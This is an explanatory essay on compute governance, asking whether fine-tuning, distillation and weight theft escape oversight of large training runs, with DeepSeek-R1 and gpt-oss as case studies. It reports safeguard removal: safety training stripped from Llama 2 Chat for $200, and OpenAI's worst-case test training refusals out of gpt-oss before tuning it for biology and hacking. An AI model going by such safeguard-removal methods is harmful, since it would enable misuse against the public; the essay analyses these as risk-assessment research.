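# Whether cheap routes to AI capability depend on someone else's large training run

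## The argument that every cheap route starts from an expensive training run

Compute governance is the attempt to oversee artificial intelligence by controlling the computing power used to develop it. Building a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, which few organisations can pay for. But developers can also get strong models cheaply by adapting, imitating or stealing one that somebody else has paid for. Critics argue that these shortcuts let developers get around compute governance. Its defenders reply that every shortcut depends on an earlier large training run, so controlling large runs still constrains the developers who use shortcuts. Whether the defenders are right depends on how models are made and what each shortcut takes from an earlier model.

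### How a language model comes into being

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. The weights start out random. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, the network processes trillions of tokens (words and fragments of words) from books, code and websites, and the training program repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the network predicts the next token a little better. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, engineers make the model useful by training it further on examples of good answers and, increasingly, by using reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the program reinforces whatever led to success.

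The finished weights are a file, and whoever has the file can run the model and alter it. Many companies keep the file private and sell access through an API, an interface that takes a user's text and returns the model's reply. Others publish the weights for anyone to download. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that even these developers hand over the model without the capacity to produce it. The person who downloads the weights doesn't get the training data or the chips.

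Developers measure training compute in FLOP, meaning single arithmetic operations. A standard rule of thumb gives:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token: roughly one multiplication and one addition to make the prediction, and about four more operations to work out how to correct the weights. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, uses 37 billion of its parameters on any given token. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) puts the training text of leading models at around 15 trillion tokens. Using that figure for R1 gives 6 × 37 billion × 15 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The research organisation Epoch AI, which also counts post-training, estimates 4 × 10^24 in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to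 Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary of that report.

### Three ways to start from somebody else's model

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model. It starts from the model's weights and so benefits from the compute used in pretraining. This inherited compute can be far larger than the added compute, which is what the fine-tuner uses. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, a model whose weights Meta had published, with $200 and a single graphics chip. A developer who has downloaded the weights can do this without anyone's permission.

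In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the strict sense, the student learns to imitate the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token. Outsiders usually can't see those probabilities, but they can get the text of the teacher's answers through an API, and people now call training on that text distillation too. An early success was DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute, according to a 2025 essay by Epoch AI and policy writers from Google DeepMind. That 3% leaves out the teacher's own training, which used most of the compute. The student is often a pretrained model itself, so a distilled model can benefit from the compute used in both the teacher's training and its own pretraining.

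Distillation takes more than access to a stronger model's outputs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that the student model's capability depends partly on how many outputs its developer can collect and partly on the compute available for training it. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Nathan Lambert describes training on a frontier model's answers as the start of a long process. A developer who wants to come near GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, two strong Chinese open models, still has to generate and filter more data and then do a lot of reinforcement learning.

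Someone who steals a model's weights benefits from all the compute used to train it and needs only the chips to run it. Sastry and colleagues suggest that a single copy may need only a few dozen chips, and they name hacking and insider espionage as ways to steal the weights. The owner cannot recall the stolen copy, but the thief would have to steal again to get the owner's next model.

### Why regulators look at large runs

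The classic case for compute governance comes from the same 2024 paper, in which Sastry and colleagues compare the inputs to an AI model (data, algorithms, compute and human talent) and find that compute is by far the easiest to govern because it is physical. Regulators can detect large clusters, since 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. They can also count chips and withhold them, because a chip's owner can cut a customer off and a chip that is busy with one job cannot do another. The supply chain is also narrow. TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML builds.

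A trained model is hard to detect, and anyone who has the file can copy it at almost no cost, so Sastry and colleagues want oversight to begin before the model exists. Rules about how people may use AI will not reach someone who steals the weights, or who downloads them and runs them on rented machines. Advocates of compute governance therefore give the ease of copying as one of the main reasons for it, though critics cite it as an objection.

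Sastry and colleagues put the cost of renting enough compute for a run of 10^26 operations at $100 million or more, and expected only large companies to spend that much. Lawmakers have written thresholds of this kind into rules. But Sastry and colleagues also concede that the compute needed for any given capability falls every year, that some dangerous models may be small and specialised, and that the $200 experiment on Llama 2 shows how cheaply a model can be changed after release. They say governments will need other tools for these cases.

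### The argument, step by step

Written out in full, the defenders' reply has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Dangerous capabilities first appear in models that come out of the largest training runs.
2. Every cheap route takes a product of such a run as its input.
3. That product limits what the cheap route can yield.
4. Therefore whoever governs the largest runs limits what everyone can do.

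*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) gives a reason to expect new dangers to appear first among the developers who spend the most. Better chips and algorithms keep lowering the price of any given level of performance. This lets more developers afford what used to be the best performance (the access effect), but it also lets the biggest spenders go further than anyone could before (the performance effect). The biggest spenders therefore tend to reach each new capability first, and other developers reach it later.

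This is a conceptual model, and its curves are only illustrative. Specialised systems are an acknowledged exception to it. Pilz and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took 10^20 FLOP to train, while Epoch AI estimates 3 × 10^21. The estimates differ by a factor of thirty, but both are less than a thousandth of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1. Tools related to AlphaFold 2 could matter for biological weapons.

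Caputo worries more broadly that regulators focused on pretraining because its scale made progress visible and roughly predictable, and that this approach would stop working if the gains moved to reasoning methods applied later. The worry has some basis. Pretraining once made up 90 to 99% of training compute, but by 2025, Epoch AI reported in its essay with writers from Google DeepMind, compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months. The essay also notes that reasoning training relies on a strong base model, and predicts that frontier capabilities will keep arising where developers spend the most compute. If that is right, the premise still holds, provided that regulators count post-training as part of the run.

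Cheap routes need not start from one of the largest training runs. Fine-tuning, distillation and theft all require an existing model, but a good model can be trained with far less compute than the largest ones. DeepSeek-R1 took about one twenty-fifth of 10^26 FLOP, and a regulator who watches only the largest runs would not have looked at it. Developers also train some models from scratch, at ever lower cost.

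### A ceiling or a delay

Most of the dispute is about the third premise, which has a strong and a weak version. The strong version, the ceiling claim, is that derived models cannot exceed what frontier runs have already produced. The weak version, the delay claim, is that control of frontier runs determines when a capability first appears and how soon it spreads, but does not stop it for good.

An unchanged copy of a stolen model can do no more than the original, but further training can take it past that limit. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI's o1-high, which was probably built from GPT-4o, scored 77%, and Epoch AI guesses that the extra training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Some of the gain came from letting the model reason for longer before it answered. Reinforcement learning on problems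 with checkable answers also adds information that did not come from the base model or any teacher model.

Any ceiling must therefore be economic, because developers with more compute can use the same tricks and stay ahead. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* asks whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute can compete with them. They might invent better algorithms, copy the leaders' innovations, or train on the leaders' outputs (distillation). The essay argues that only new algorithms could take them past the frontier, since copying and distillation mainly help a company catch up. For broad capabilities, distillation probably cuts the compute needed several times over, but not tenfold. The author calls the evidence patchy and the conclusion a weak guess. He also concedes that catching up makes it easier to leapfrog the leaders later, which weakens the case for a ceiling, since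 a follower that has caught up could then pass the leaders with one good idea.

*Thomson* (2026), which favours building national models by continuing to train open-weight ones, goes further. It argues that such training could close the remaining gap and might produce models that surpass some of the world's most competitive ones, and that after a few rounds it hardly matters that the first began with somebody else's weights. This is a prediction from advocates of the method, and surpassing some of the leading models is easier than surpassing all of them. The prediction also leaves open how much compute those rounds would take. If each needs a great many chips, the successor is itself a large training run, which a regulator can find in the usual way. Compute governance faces a harder problem if a modest amount of added compute makes a model better than every frontier model so far.

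The delay claim is weaker and better supported. Epoch AI finds that open models trail the frontier by a roughly constant lag, as the claim would predict. Delay also has value, since Pilz and colleagues regard the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious users as a chance for society to prepare defences. But a steady lag is consistent with both claims. While the frontier keeps moving, followers who stay behind it look the same whether something limits their capability or they are merely late. The difference would show only if the frontier stopped and the followers had time to keep working.

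### A run somewhere and a run within reach

Even if every cheap model derives from an expensive training run, this helps a regulator only if the regulator can still affect that run.

The large training run that a cheap route depends on may already be finished. A regulator can stop future training but cannot withdraw weights that people have already downloaded, so *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats the period before release as the most important. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) gives Llama 3.1-405B as the largest published open model by training compute. It has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP by the rule of thumb of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Anyone can build on that training today, and could still do so if new runs were banned.

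The run may also take place in another country or be hidden. The same paper on distributed training examines whether a developer could evade oversight by pretraining a model of that size over consumer-grade internet connections, using many small sites that each have no more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips.

A regulator sometimes has authority over the developer of the original model but not over the laboratory that distills it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes the rapid progress of three Chinese laboratories in significant part to capabilities they extracted from American models. The company concludes that American export controls on chips still make sense, because extraction at scale also requires advanced chips. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the matter, since it owns the Claude models and has long supported those controls. IAPS's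 *AI Distillation Attacks* makes the same point about chips but cites Anthropic for it, so it adds no independent evidence. Even on Anthropic's account, the dependence ends if the laboratories publish the weights of their distilled models, because the capabilities then spread beyond any single government's control.

### What governing a run can mean

"Governing the run" covers several different measures, which block different routes. A government can forbid the run, which prevents any models that would have been derived from the resulting model. But this also means giving up that model, and it doesn't affect models that already exist.

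A regulator can allow the run and set conditions on release, for instance that the developer test the model before publishing the weights, or not publish them at all. Withholding the weights stops outsiders from fine-tuning them, but it does not stop distillation, because API customers can still collect the model's answers. Requiring strong security for the weights guards against theft and leaks, but does nothing about copies the developer gives away on purpose.

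Lastly, a government or a company can restrict who may use the finished model. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and Just Security has discussed US export controls that single out Anthropic's models. Such limits are aimed mainly at distillation, but customers can evade them by buying through intermediaries. Existing law gives a developer little protection. The Institute for Law & AI explains that a trade secret has to be secret, and anyone with an account can get a model's ordinary answers. The developer's surest defence is to keep its best model for itself or a few chosen customers, but it loses sales by doing so.

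Arguments about "the training run" often slide from one of these measures to another, so that a failure of access limits, say, passes for a failure of compute governance as a whole. Four questions keep them apart in any particular case:

1. What did the derived model inherit? It may be weights, a teacher's answers or both, and the run behind them may or may not have been among the largest of its time.
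2. How much compute did its maker add, and did that buy anything the source could not already do?
3. Did access to the source have to continue? One download is enough for fine-tuning, whereas a distiller who wants to keep up has to return for each new teacher.
4. Which control would have made a difference: a ban on the original run, conditions on release, better security, limits on access, or none of them?

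## DeepSeek-R1 and the smaller models trained on its answers

The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek published the clearest measurements on these questions when it released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek turned a base model into a reasoning model, trained six smaller models on text from the same project, and then tried to get one small model to the same level without a teacher model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is the company's own account. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the peer-reviewed version, published in Nature that September. DeepSeek tested its own models, but it put their weights online, so others can repeat the tests.

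### R1-Zero, a reasoning model without a teacher

DeepSeek built R1 from V3-Base, the base model for its December 2024 model V3. V3-Base has 671 billion total parameters, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to this base model, with no worked examples from people or another model to imitate. The model trained on about 26,000 maths problems, 17,000 programming tasks, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles, all with answers a program could check. It wrote 16 answers to each question, and the program rewarded correct results and use of a required layout.

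The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares each answer with the other answers to the same question. If answer i earns the reward r_i, its "advantage" is:

A_i = (r_i − the group's mean reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely, while two other terms in the formula keep each update small. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing about correctness from that question. The method therefore needs a base model that can already solve some of the problems some of the time.

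V3-Base was good enough for the training to work. Over 10,400 steps, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer, and it began to check and revise its work. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common.

R1-Zero's reinforcement learning run used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours. That is 101,000 chip-hours, or $202,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. In an essay with writers from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI put the run at a fifth of the base model's pretraining compute, which now looks too high. DeepSeek's 2024 technical report on V3, the base model, gives about 2.7 million H800 chip-hours for pretraining, which would put the run at about 4% of pretraining compute.

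### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was awkward to use. It mixed English and Chinese in the same answer, its reasoning was hard to read, and it was weak at anything without a checkable result. DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and built R1 in stages:

1. It collected a few thousand worked examples. Most of the reasoning came from R1-Zero's correct answers, which human annotators and a language model rewrote in a more conversational style.
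2. It fine-tuned V3-Base on these examples and ran reinforcement learning again.
3. It had the resulting model answer a large set of questions and kept about 600,000 correct answers. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other general tasks, partly from V3's own post-training data.
4. It fine-tuned V3-Base afresh on all 800,000 examples and finished with another round of reinforcement learning.

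So R1 is itself partly a distilled model, whose teachers were earlier models that DeepSeek had made from the same base.

The extra stages did little for R1's maths and science. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, against 77.9% for R1-Zero, but fell slightly behind on GPQA Diamond, with 71.5% against 75.8%. Its programming improved a good deal, from 50.0% for R1-Zero to 65.9% on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming-contest tasks. Its general usefulness improved even more, from 24.7% to 87.6% on AlpacaEval, where another language model judges everyday answers.

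These results put R1 close to OpenAI's o1, which scored 79.2% on the same AIME. The exam has only 30 problems, so that is effectively a tie. On the 2025 exam, which postdates R1's training, o1 scored 80% and R1 75%. o1 also did better on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, scoring 47.0% to R1's 30.1%. Epoch AI speculatively guesses that training o1 took 4 × 10^25 FLOP, ten times its estimate for R1. OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, so DeepSeek roughly caught up in four months with what may have been a tenth of the training compute. The delay claim predicts this kind of result, though the delay was short.

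### Six students

DeepSeek next used the same 800,000 examples to fine-tune six models published by other companies, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family. It used no reinforcement learning on them. Epoch AI describes this as distillation in the strict sense, with access to the teacher's probabilities, but Guo and colleagues describe ordinary fine-tuning on text. Fine-tuning on text doesn't require those probabilities, so an outsider can do it with any teacher whose full reasoning is visible.

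The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved in a single attempt, averaged over many attempts. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems.

| Model | Starting point | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| 70B student | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| 32B student | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
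| 14B student | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| 8B student | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| 7B student | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| 1.5B student | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o | (comparison) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The smallest student has 1.5 billion parameters and could run on a laptop, yet it solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o. It did worse than GPT-4o on programming and on science questions. Its score of 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, the science test, isn't much better than the 25% or so expected from guessing among four options. Reasoning habits seem to transfer to a small model more easily than knowledge does.

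The starting model still mattered a lot. In the fourth stage of the R1 project, DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on the same 800,000 examples it used for the smaller models. The resulting version of R1, before the final reinforcement learning, scored 78.1% on the AIME and 71.2% on GPQA Diamond. With the same examples, Qwen2.5-32B scored 72.6% and 62.1%, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 28.9% and 33.8%. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because DeepSeek adjusted the training settings from model to model, the two smallest Qwen models specialise in maths, and the larger Llama had already been through Meta's post-training. But those differences can hardly explain the gap of nearly fifty points on the AIME between this version of R1 and the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

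Some of the scores may also overstate the smaller models' ability. DeepSeek filtered test questions out of its own training data, but admits that its filter would miss paraphrases. It had no control over what Alibaba and Meta used in pretraining. The 2024 AIME was public before most of these base models came out, so their pretraining data could have included its questions.

No student beat R1 on any test in the table. This is weak evidence for the ceiling claim, because DeepSeek didn't try to make the students outperform R1. It left reinforcement learning on the students to other researchers and expected this to raise their scores substantially.

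### One base model with and without a teacher

DeepSeek also tested how much the teacher model had contributed. It trained Qwen2.5-32B, the base of its best student model at maths, for more than 10,000 steps using the same method as for R1-Zero, reinforcement learning on maths, programming and science problems.

| Training given to Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
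|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Fine-tuning on the 800,000 examples | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

The distilled model did better on every test, and training it took less work for the student's developer. At 512 answers per step, the reinforcement-learning run had to generate more than five million answers and learn from them, while the distilled model was trained on 800,000 ready-made examples, two or three times each.

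This comparison approximates the case that matters for governing large runs, in which someone prevents R1 but not Qwen2.5-32B. A developer with DeepSeek's training method could still have reached about 47% on the AIME, near the 50.0% of QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba's own reasoning model at the time, and five times GPT-4o's score. Training on R1's answers instead would have added 26 points on the AIME and 7 on GPQA Diamond. Control over R1's training run would therefore have held this developer back but not stopped it.

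It is hard to say how long the lack of a teacher would have held the developer back. DeepSeek reports only one run on one base model, using a method that it scaled up for a model twenty times the size. Someone with a better method could narrow the gap without a teacher, and then the 26-point difference would reflect only the state of reinforcement learning in January 2025.

R1-Zero is evidence that a teacher isn't necessary if the base model is strong enough. It scored 77.9% on the AIME without one, more than any of the distilled students. A developer can therefore get to this level with either a strong base model and a lot of reinforcement learning, or a weaker base model and answers from somebody else's model. The second route is cheaper, but only for a developer who doesn't have to pay for the teacher. Guo and colleagues similarly conclude that distillation is economical and effective,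 but that going "beyond the boundaries of human intelligence" may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

It isn't clear how strong the base has to be. Early in the project, DeepSeek tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Neither improved meaningfully on the AIME, and both tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters did improve. But DeepSeek also reports success with Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model that specialises in maths. After about 10,000 training steps it scored 22.3% on the AIME, compared with 7.9% for the version that Alibaba had given ordinary post-training. The specialised model probably got more problems right at the start, which would have given the training something to reinforce. Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds abilities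 or only draws out those the base already has, but either way the method depends on the base.

### What the 32B student inherited and what it added

The distilled 32-billion-parameter model descends from two pretraining runs. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens, by its own account, so the rule of thumb gives:

6 × 32 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP

Pretraining V3-Base, the teacher's base model, took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly the same as pretraining the student's base model. V3-Base is far larger, but it uses only 37 billion parameters for each token, and it was trained on fewer tokens.

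The added compute is tiny by comparison. The 804,745 examples average 5,355 tokens each, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total. One pass over them costs:

6 × 32 billion × 4.3 billion ≈ 8.3 × 10^20 FLOP

DeepSeek's two or three passes took between 1.7 and 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP. That is at most 0.07% of the compute Alibaba used to train the base model, and adding the teacher's pretraining to Alibaba's total cuts that share by about half. At a typical training rate of 4 × 10^14 operations a second on an H800, three passes would take about 1,700 chip-hours and cost around $3,500.

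Turning the base model into a good teacher and running that teacher to produce examples also cost money. DeepSeek reports 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000, for everything from R1-Zero to R1, including 5,000 hours to create the fine-tuning data. These figures leave out failed experiments, salaries and the pretraining of V3. Epoch AI points out that compute rules typically count only the student's own training, which in this case would miss almost all of the compute.

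This case fits the premise that cheap routes start from an expensive run, since neither $3,500 nor $294,000 would have produced a reasoning model without the pretraining. But the two pretraining runs together used only about 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a fifth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1-405B. To prevent the smaller model from being trained, a regulator would have needed a compute limit of about one-thirtieth of 10^26 FLOP and authority over two Chinese companies.

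Conditions on release could also have made a difference, but only if the companies had set them before publishing the models. Alibaba had published Qwen2.5-32B, and DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. Anyone who has downloaded both models can generate examples and train new student models indefinitely, without further access to either company. Better security or limits on customers would not have prevented this, because both companies published the weights.

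### Why imitation had disappointed in 2023

Two years earlier, training on a stronger model's answers had seemed to yield much less. In March 2023 Taori and colleagues at Stanford released Alpaca, a version of Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA that they had fine-tuned on 52,000 examples from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The project cost less than $600. In a small blind comparison, the researchers preferred Alpaca's answers about as often as text-davinci-003's. Many developers copied the method.

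Gudibande and colleagues tested such models more strictly in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained students of up to 13 billion parameters on as many as 150 million tokens, mostly of ChatGPT's output. Human raters at first rated the students about as good as ChatGPT. But on tests of factual knowledge, programming and other skills, the students closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT unless the training examples covered the task being tested. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style without its accuracy. A better base model helped far more than more imitation data.

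R1's students did better for several reasons. DeepSeek used about thirty times as much text as the largest of those 2023 experiments. Alpaca's examples were mostly short answers, which show a student what a good reply looks like but not how to arrive at it. DeepSeek's maths examples run to about 6,000 tokens each and include the false starts and the checking, so imitating their style comes close to imitating the method. DeepSeek also removed reasoning that led to a wrong answer. The base models had improved as well. Qwen2.5 was trained on 18 trillion tokens, compared with about one trillion for the LLaMA model behind Alpaca.

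The choice of tests also explains some of the difference. Contest maths tests method, and nearly half of DeepSeek's examples were maths problems. Gudibande and colleagues had also found that imitation works on tasks that the examples cover well. Epoch AI estimated that distillation from R1 reduced the pretraining compute the Qwen models needed several-fold when measured on GPQA, and by a factor of hundreds or more when measured on MATH. The estimate's author finds the size of that gap suspicious and warns against judging distillation by single benchmarks. The small students' GPQA scores suggest that the 2023 result still partly holds for knowledge.

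Two experiments from early 2025 suggest that a strong base model needs very few examples. For *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with reasoning from Google's Gemini, which took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. The model scored 50% on the 2024 AIME, or 57% when forced to keep thinking for longer. In *LIMO*, Ye and colleagues also reached 57%, using the same starting model and 817 carefully chosen examples. Both models beat the 47.0% that DeepSeek got from reinforcement learning alone, although they had the advantage of starting from a model that Alibaba had already post-trained. They fell well short of the 72.6% scored by DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's answers. If a thousand examples are enough to produce a competent reasoner, most of the ability must come from the base model. Cutting developers off from teacher models would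 then achieve less than the gap between DeepSeek's two scores implies, and developers could also easily collect a thousand answers before anyone noticed.

### Other companies' text in DeepSeek's base model

R1-Zero counts as evidence against needing a teacher only if V3-Base hadn't already learned from one. Soon after R1's release, the press reported that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on OpenAI's outputs. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek told Nature's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek conceded that the base model, like most others, had been trained on the web and so had taken in any AI-written text there.

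Guo and colleagues write that V3-Base learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books, with no deliberate use of synthetic data. But they add that some of those pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", from which the model may have picked up knowledge indirectly. They don't estimate how much of this text there was or how much it helped.

Outsiders can't check the account, because DeepSeek hasn't published the data. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover* lists the opaque disclosure of training data among the Nature article's main faults. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes a company statement that DeepSeek obtains proprietary datasets from outside suppliers under contract. That doesn't necessarily contradict the Nature article, since licensed e-books would fit both descriptions. Epoch AI mentions a method that traces a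 model's ancestry through the words it overuses. By that method, DeepSeek seems to have switched at some point from using OpenAI's outputs to using Gemini's, but the author is unsure how far to trust the method.

Even so, OpenAI's text is unlikely to explain R1-Zero's reasoning. DeepSeek gives V3-Base's knowledge cutoff as July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1. If that date is right, the OpenAI answers in V3-Base's training data came from older models, and even GPT-4o solved only 9.3% of the AIME problems. The experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B suggests the same conclusion, because Alibaba released that model in August 2024, also before o1, and it still learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning alone.

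Older models' answers could have helped less directly. They often set out a solution step by step, and Guo and colleagues credit the written reasoning in V3-Base's training text with giving the model plausible first attempts, from which reinforcement learning could select. Human textbooks and forums also contain such reasoning. Nobody has published a comparison between V3-Base and a similar model trained on text from before ChatGPT, so it is unknown how much the AI-written text contributed.

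If DeepSeek's account of its data is true, it didn't need a stronger reasoning model to make R1-Zero. DeepSeek can't claim that V3-Base is independent of OpenAI's training runs, but almost no one who has trained a model on recent web text can claim that about their own. Knowing about a dependence that broad is of little use to a regulator. OpenAI's customers had already posted its models' answers on public websites, where limits on access to the models no longer applied.

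## OpenAI's gpt-oss and how far fine-tuning can raise an open model

DeepSeek didn't try to push its students beyond their teacher. OpenAI came closer to testing this in August 2025, before it published the weights of gpt-oss, its first open language model in more than five years. Anyone can remove the safety training from an open model and then train it further on a dangerous subject, so OpenAI did both itself to see how capable the model could become. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment.

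### The worst-case test

The researchers started from a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two released models. They imagined an attacker with skilled engineers and a seven-figure dollar budget for chips. This attacker couldn't train such a model from scratch but could do a lot of extra post-training.

They first used reinforcement learning to stop the model refusing requests. Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general ability. They then trained one version for biology, with specialist questions and a web browser, and another for cybersecurity, with 264 problems from hacking competitions. They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI reasoning model, and, in biology, with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot (the maker of Kimi) and Alibaba.

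The biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model now answered questions it had refused before. The tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own four tests and did worse on the other three. On four more tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, it was about level with o3 on average and three to five points ahead of an updated version of R1 that could also browse the web. The tuned model was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

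Fine-tuning hardly changed the cybersecurity scores. The tuned model did slightly better on professional-level problems, but the gain was within the margin of error and o3 stayed ahead. In simulated computer networks, every model failed completely unless it got hints. The researchers also tried imitating a stronger model and several ways of using more attempts, but none added more than four points. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon on a promising approach, and practice on hacking problems didn't fix these weaknesses.

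### How much the test says about a ceiling

The result is what the ceiling claim predicts, since OpenAI used its best training methods and ended up with a model no better overall than one that already existed. It is weaker evidence that pretraining set the limit, because gpt-oss had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, which had probably used up the easiest gains. The experiment measured how much another round of training would add to a finished model, and the base model might have improved more with different post-training.

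The imagined budget was large for a model of this size. According to OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, training the 120b model took 2.1 million H100 hours, which would cost about $4.2 million at $2 an hour. A budget of seven figures would pay for at least about a quarter of that, and possibly all of it. But Wallace and colleagues give the seven-figure budget as an example of what an attacker might have, so we can't infer from it how much compute OpenAI itself added.

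OpenAI also used stronger models, with o3 producing some of the biology training data and a precursor to o3 supplying worked solutions for the cybersecurity experiments. The results may therefore overstate what someone could do with gpt-oss alone. They may also understate it, because the training sets were small and the tools basic. The researchers also concede that additional knowledge might have helped more than further practice at reasoning.

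This was one developer's test at one date, and anyone who later finds a better method can still apply it to the weights. Other open models have gained much more from further training. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the programming-tool company Cursor used continued pretraining and reinforcement learning to raise the Chinese open model Kimi K2.5's score on a coding test from 36.0% to 61.3%.

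OpenAI's experiment is an example of a self-imposed condition on release. The results contributed to the company's decision to release the model, largely because gpt-oss seemed to add little to what other open models could already do. Wallace and colleagues warn that this comparison isn't enough on its own, because a series of releases could reach a dangerous level of capability even if each adds only a little to the last.

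### Ability in one attempt and in many

The gpt-oss result raises the more general question of whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or only brings out those the base model already has. If it only brings them out, the base model limits what further training can achieve, and a developer can in principle find out before publishing the model how dangerous reinforcement learning could make it. If it creates new ones, that limit rises with added compute, and a base model that is safe to publish today could become dangerous after enough further training.

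Researchers usually study this with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, the model solves the first in 10% of attempts and the second in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. The average pass@k for the two problems is then:

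| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6% | 42% | over 99% |
| After training | 45% | 50% | 50% |

Training has made the model much more reliable, but the original model can solve more of the test if it gets enough attempts. If training had added new abilities, the trained model would stay ahead however many attempts both were allowed.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on maths, programming and visual problems. They mostly used Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science and maths problems, the 32-billion-parameter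 base model led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts. On the 2024 AIME, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could.

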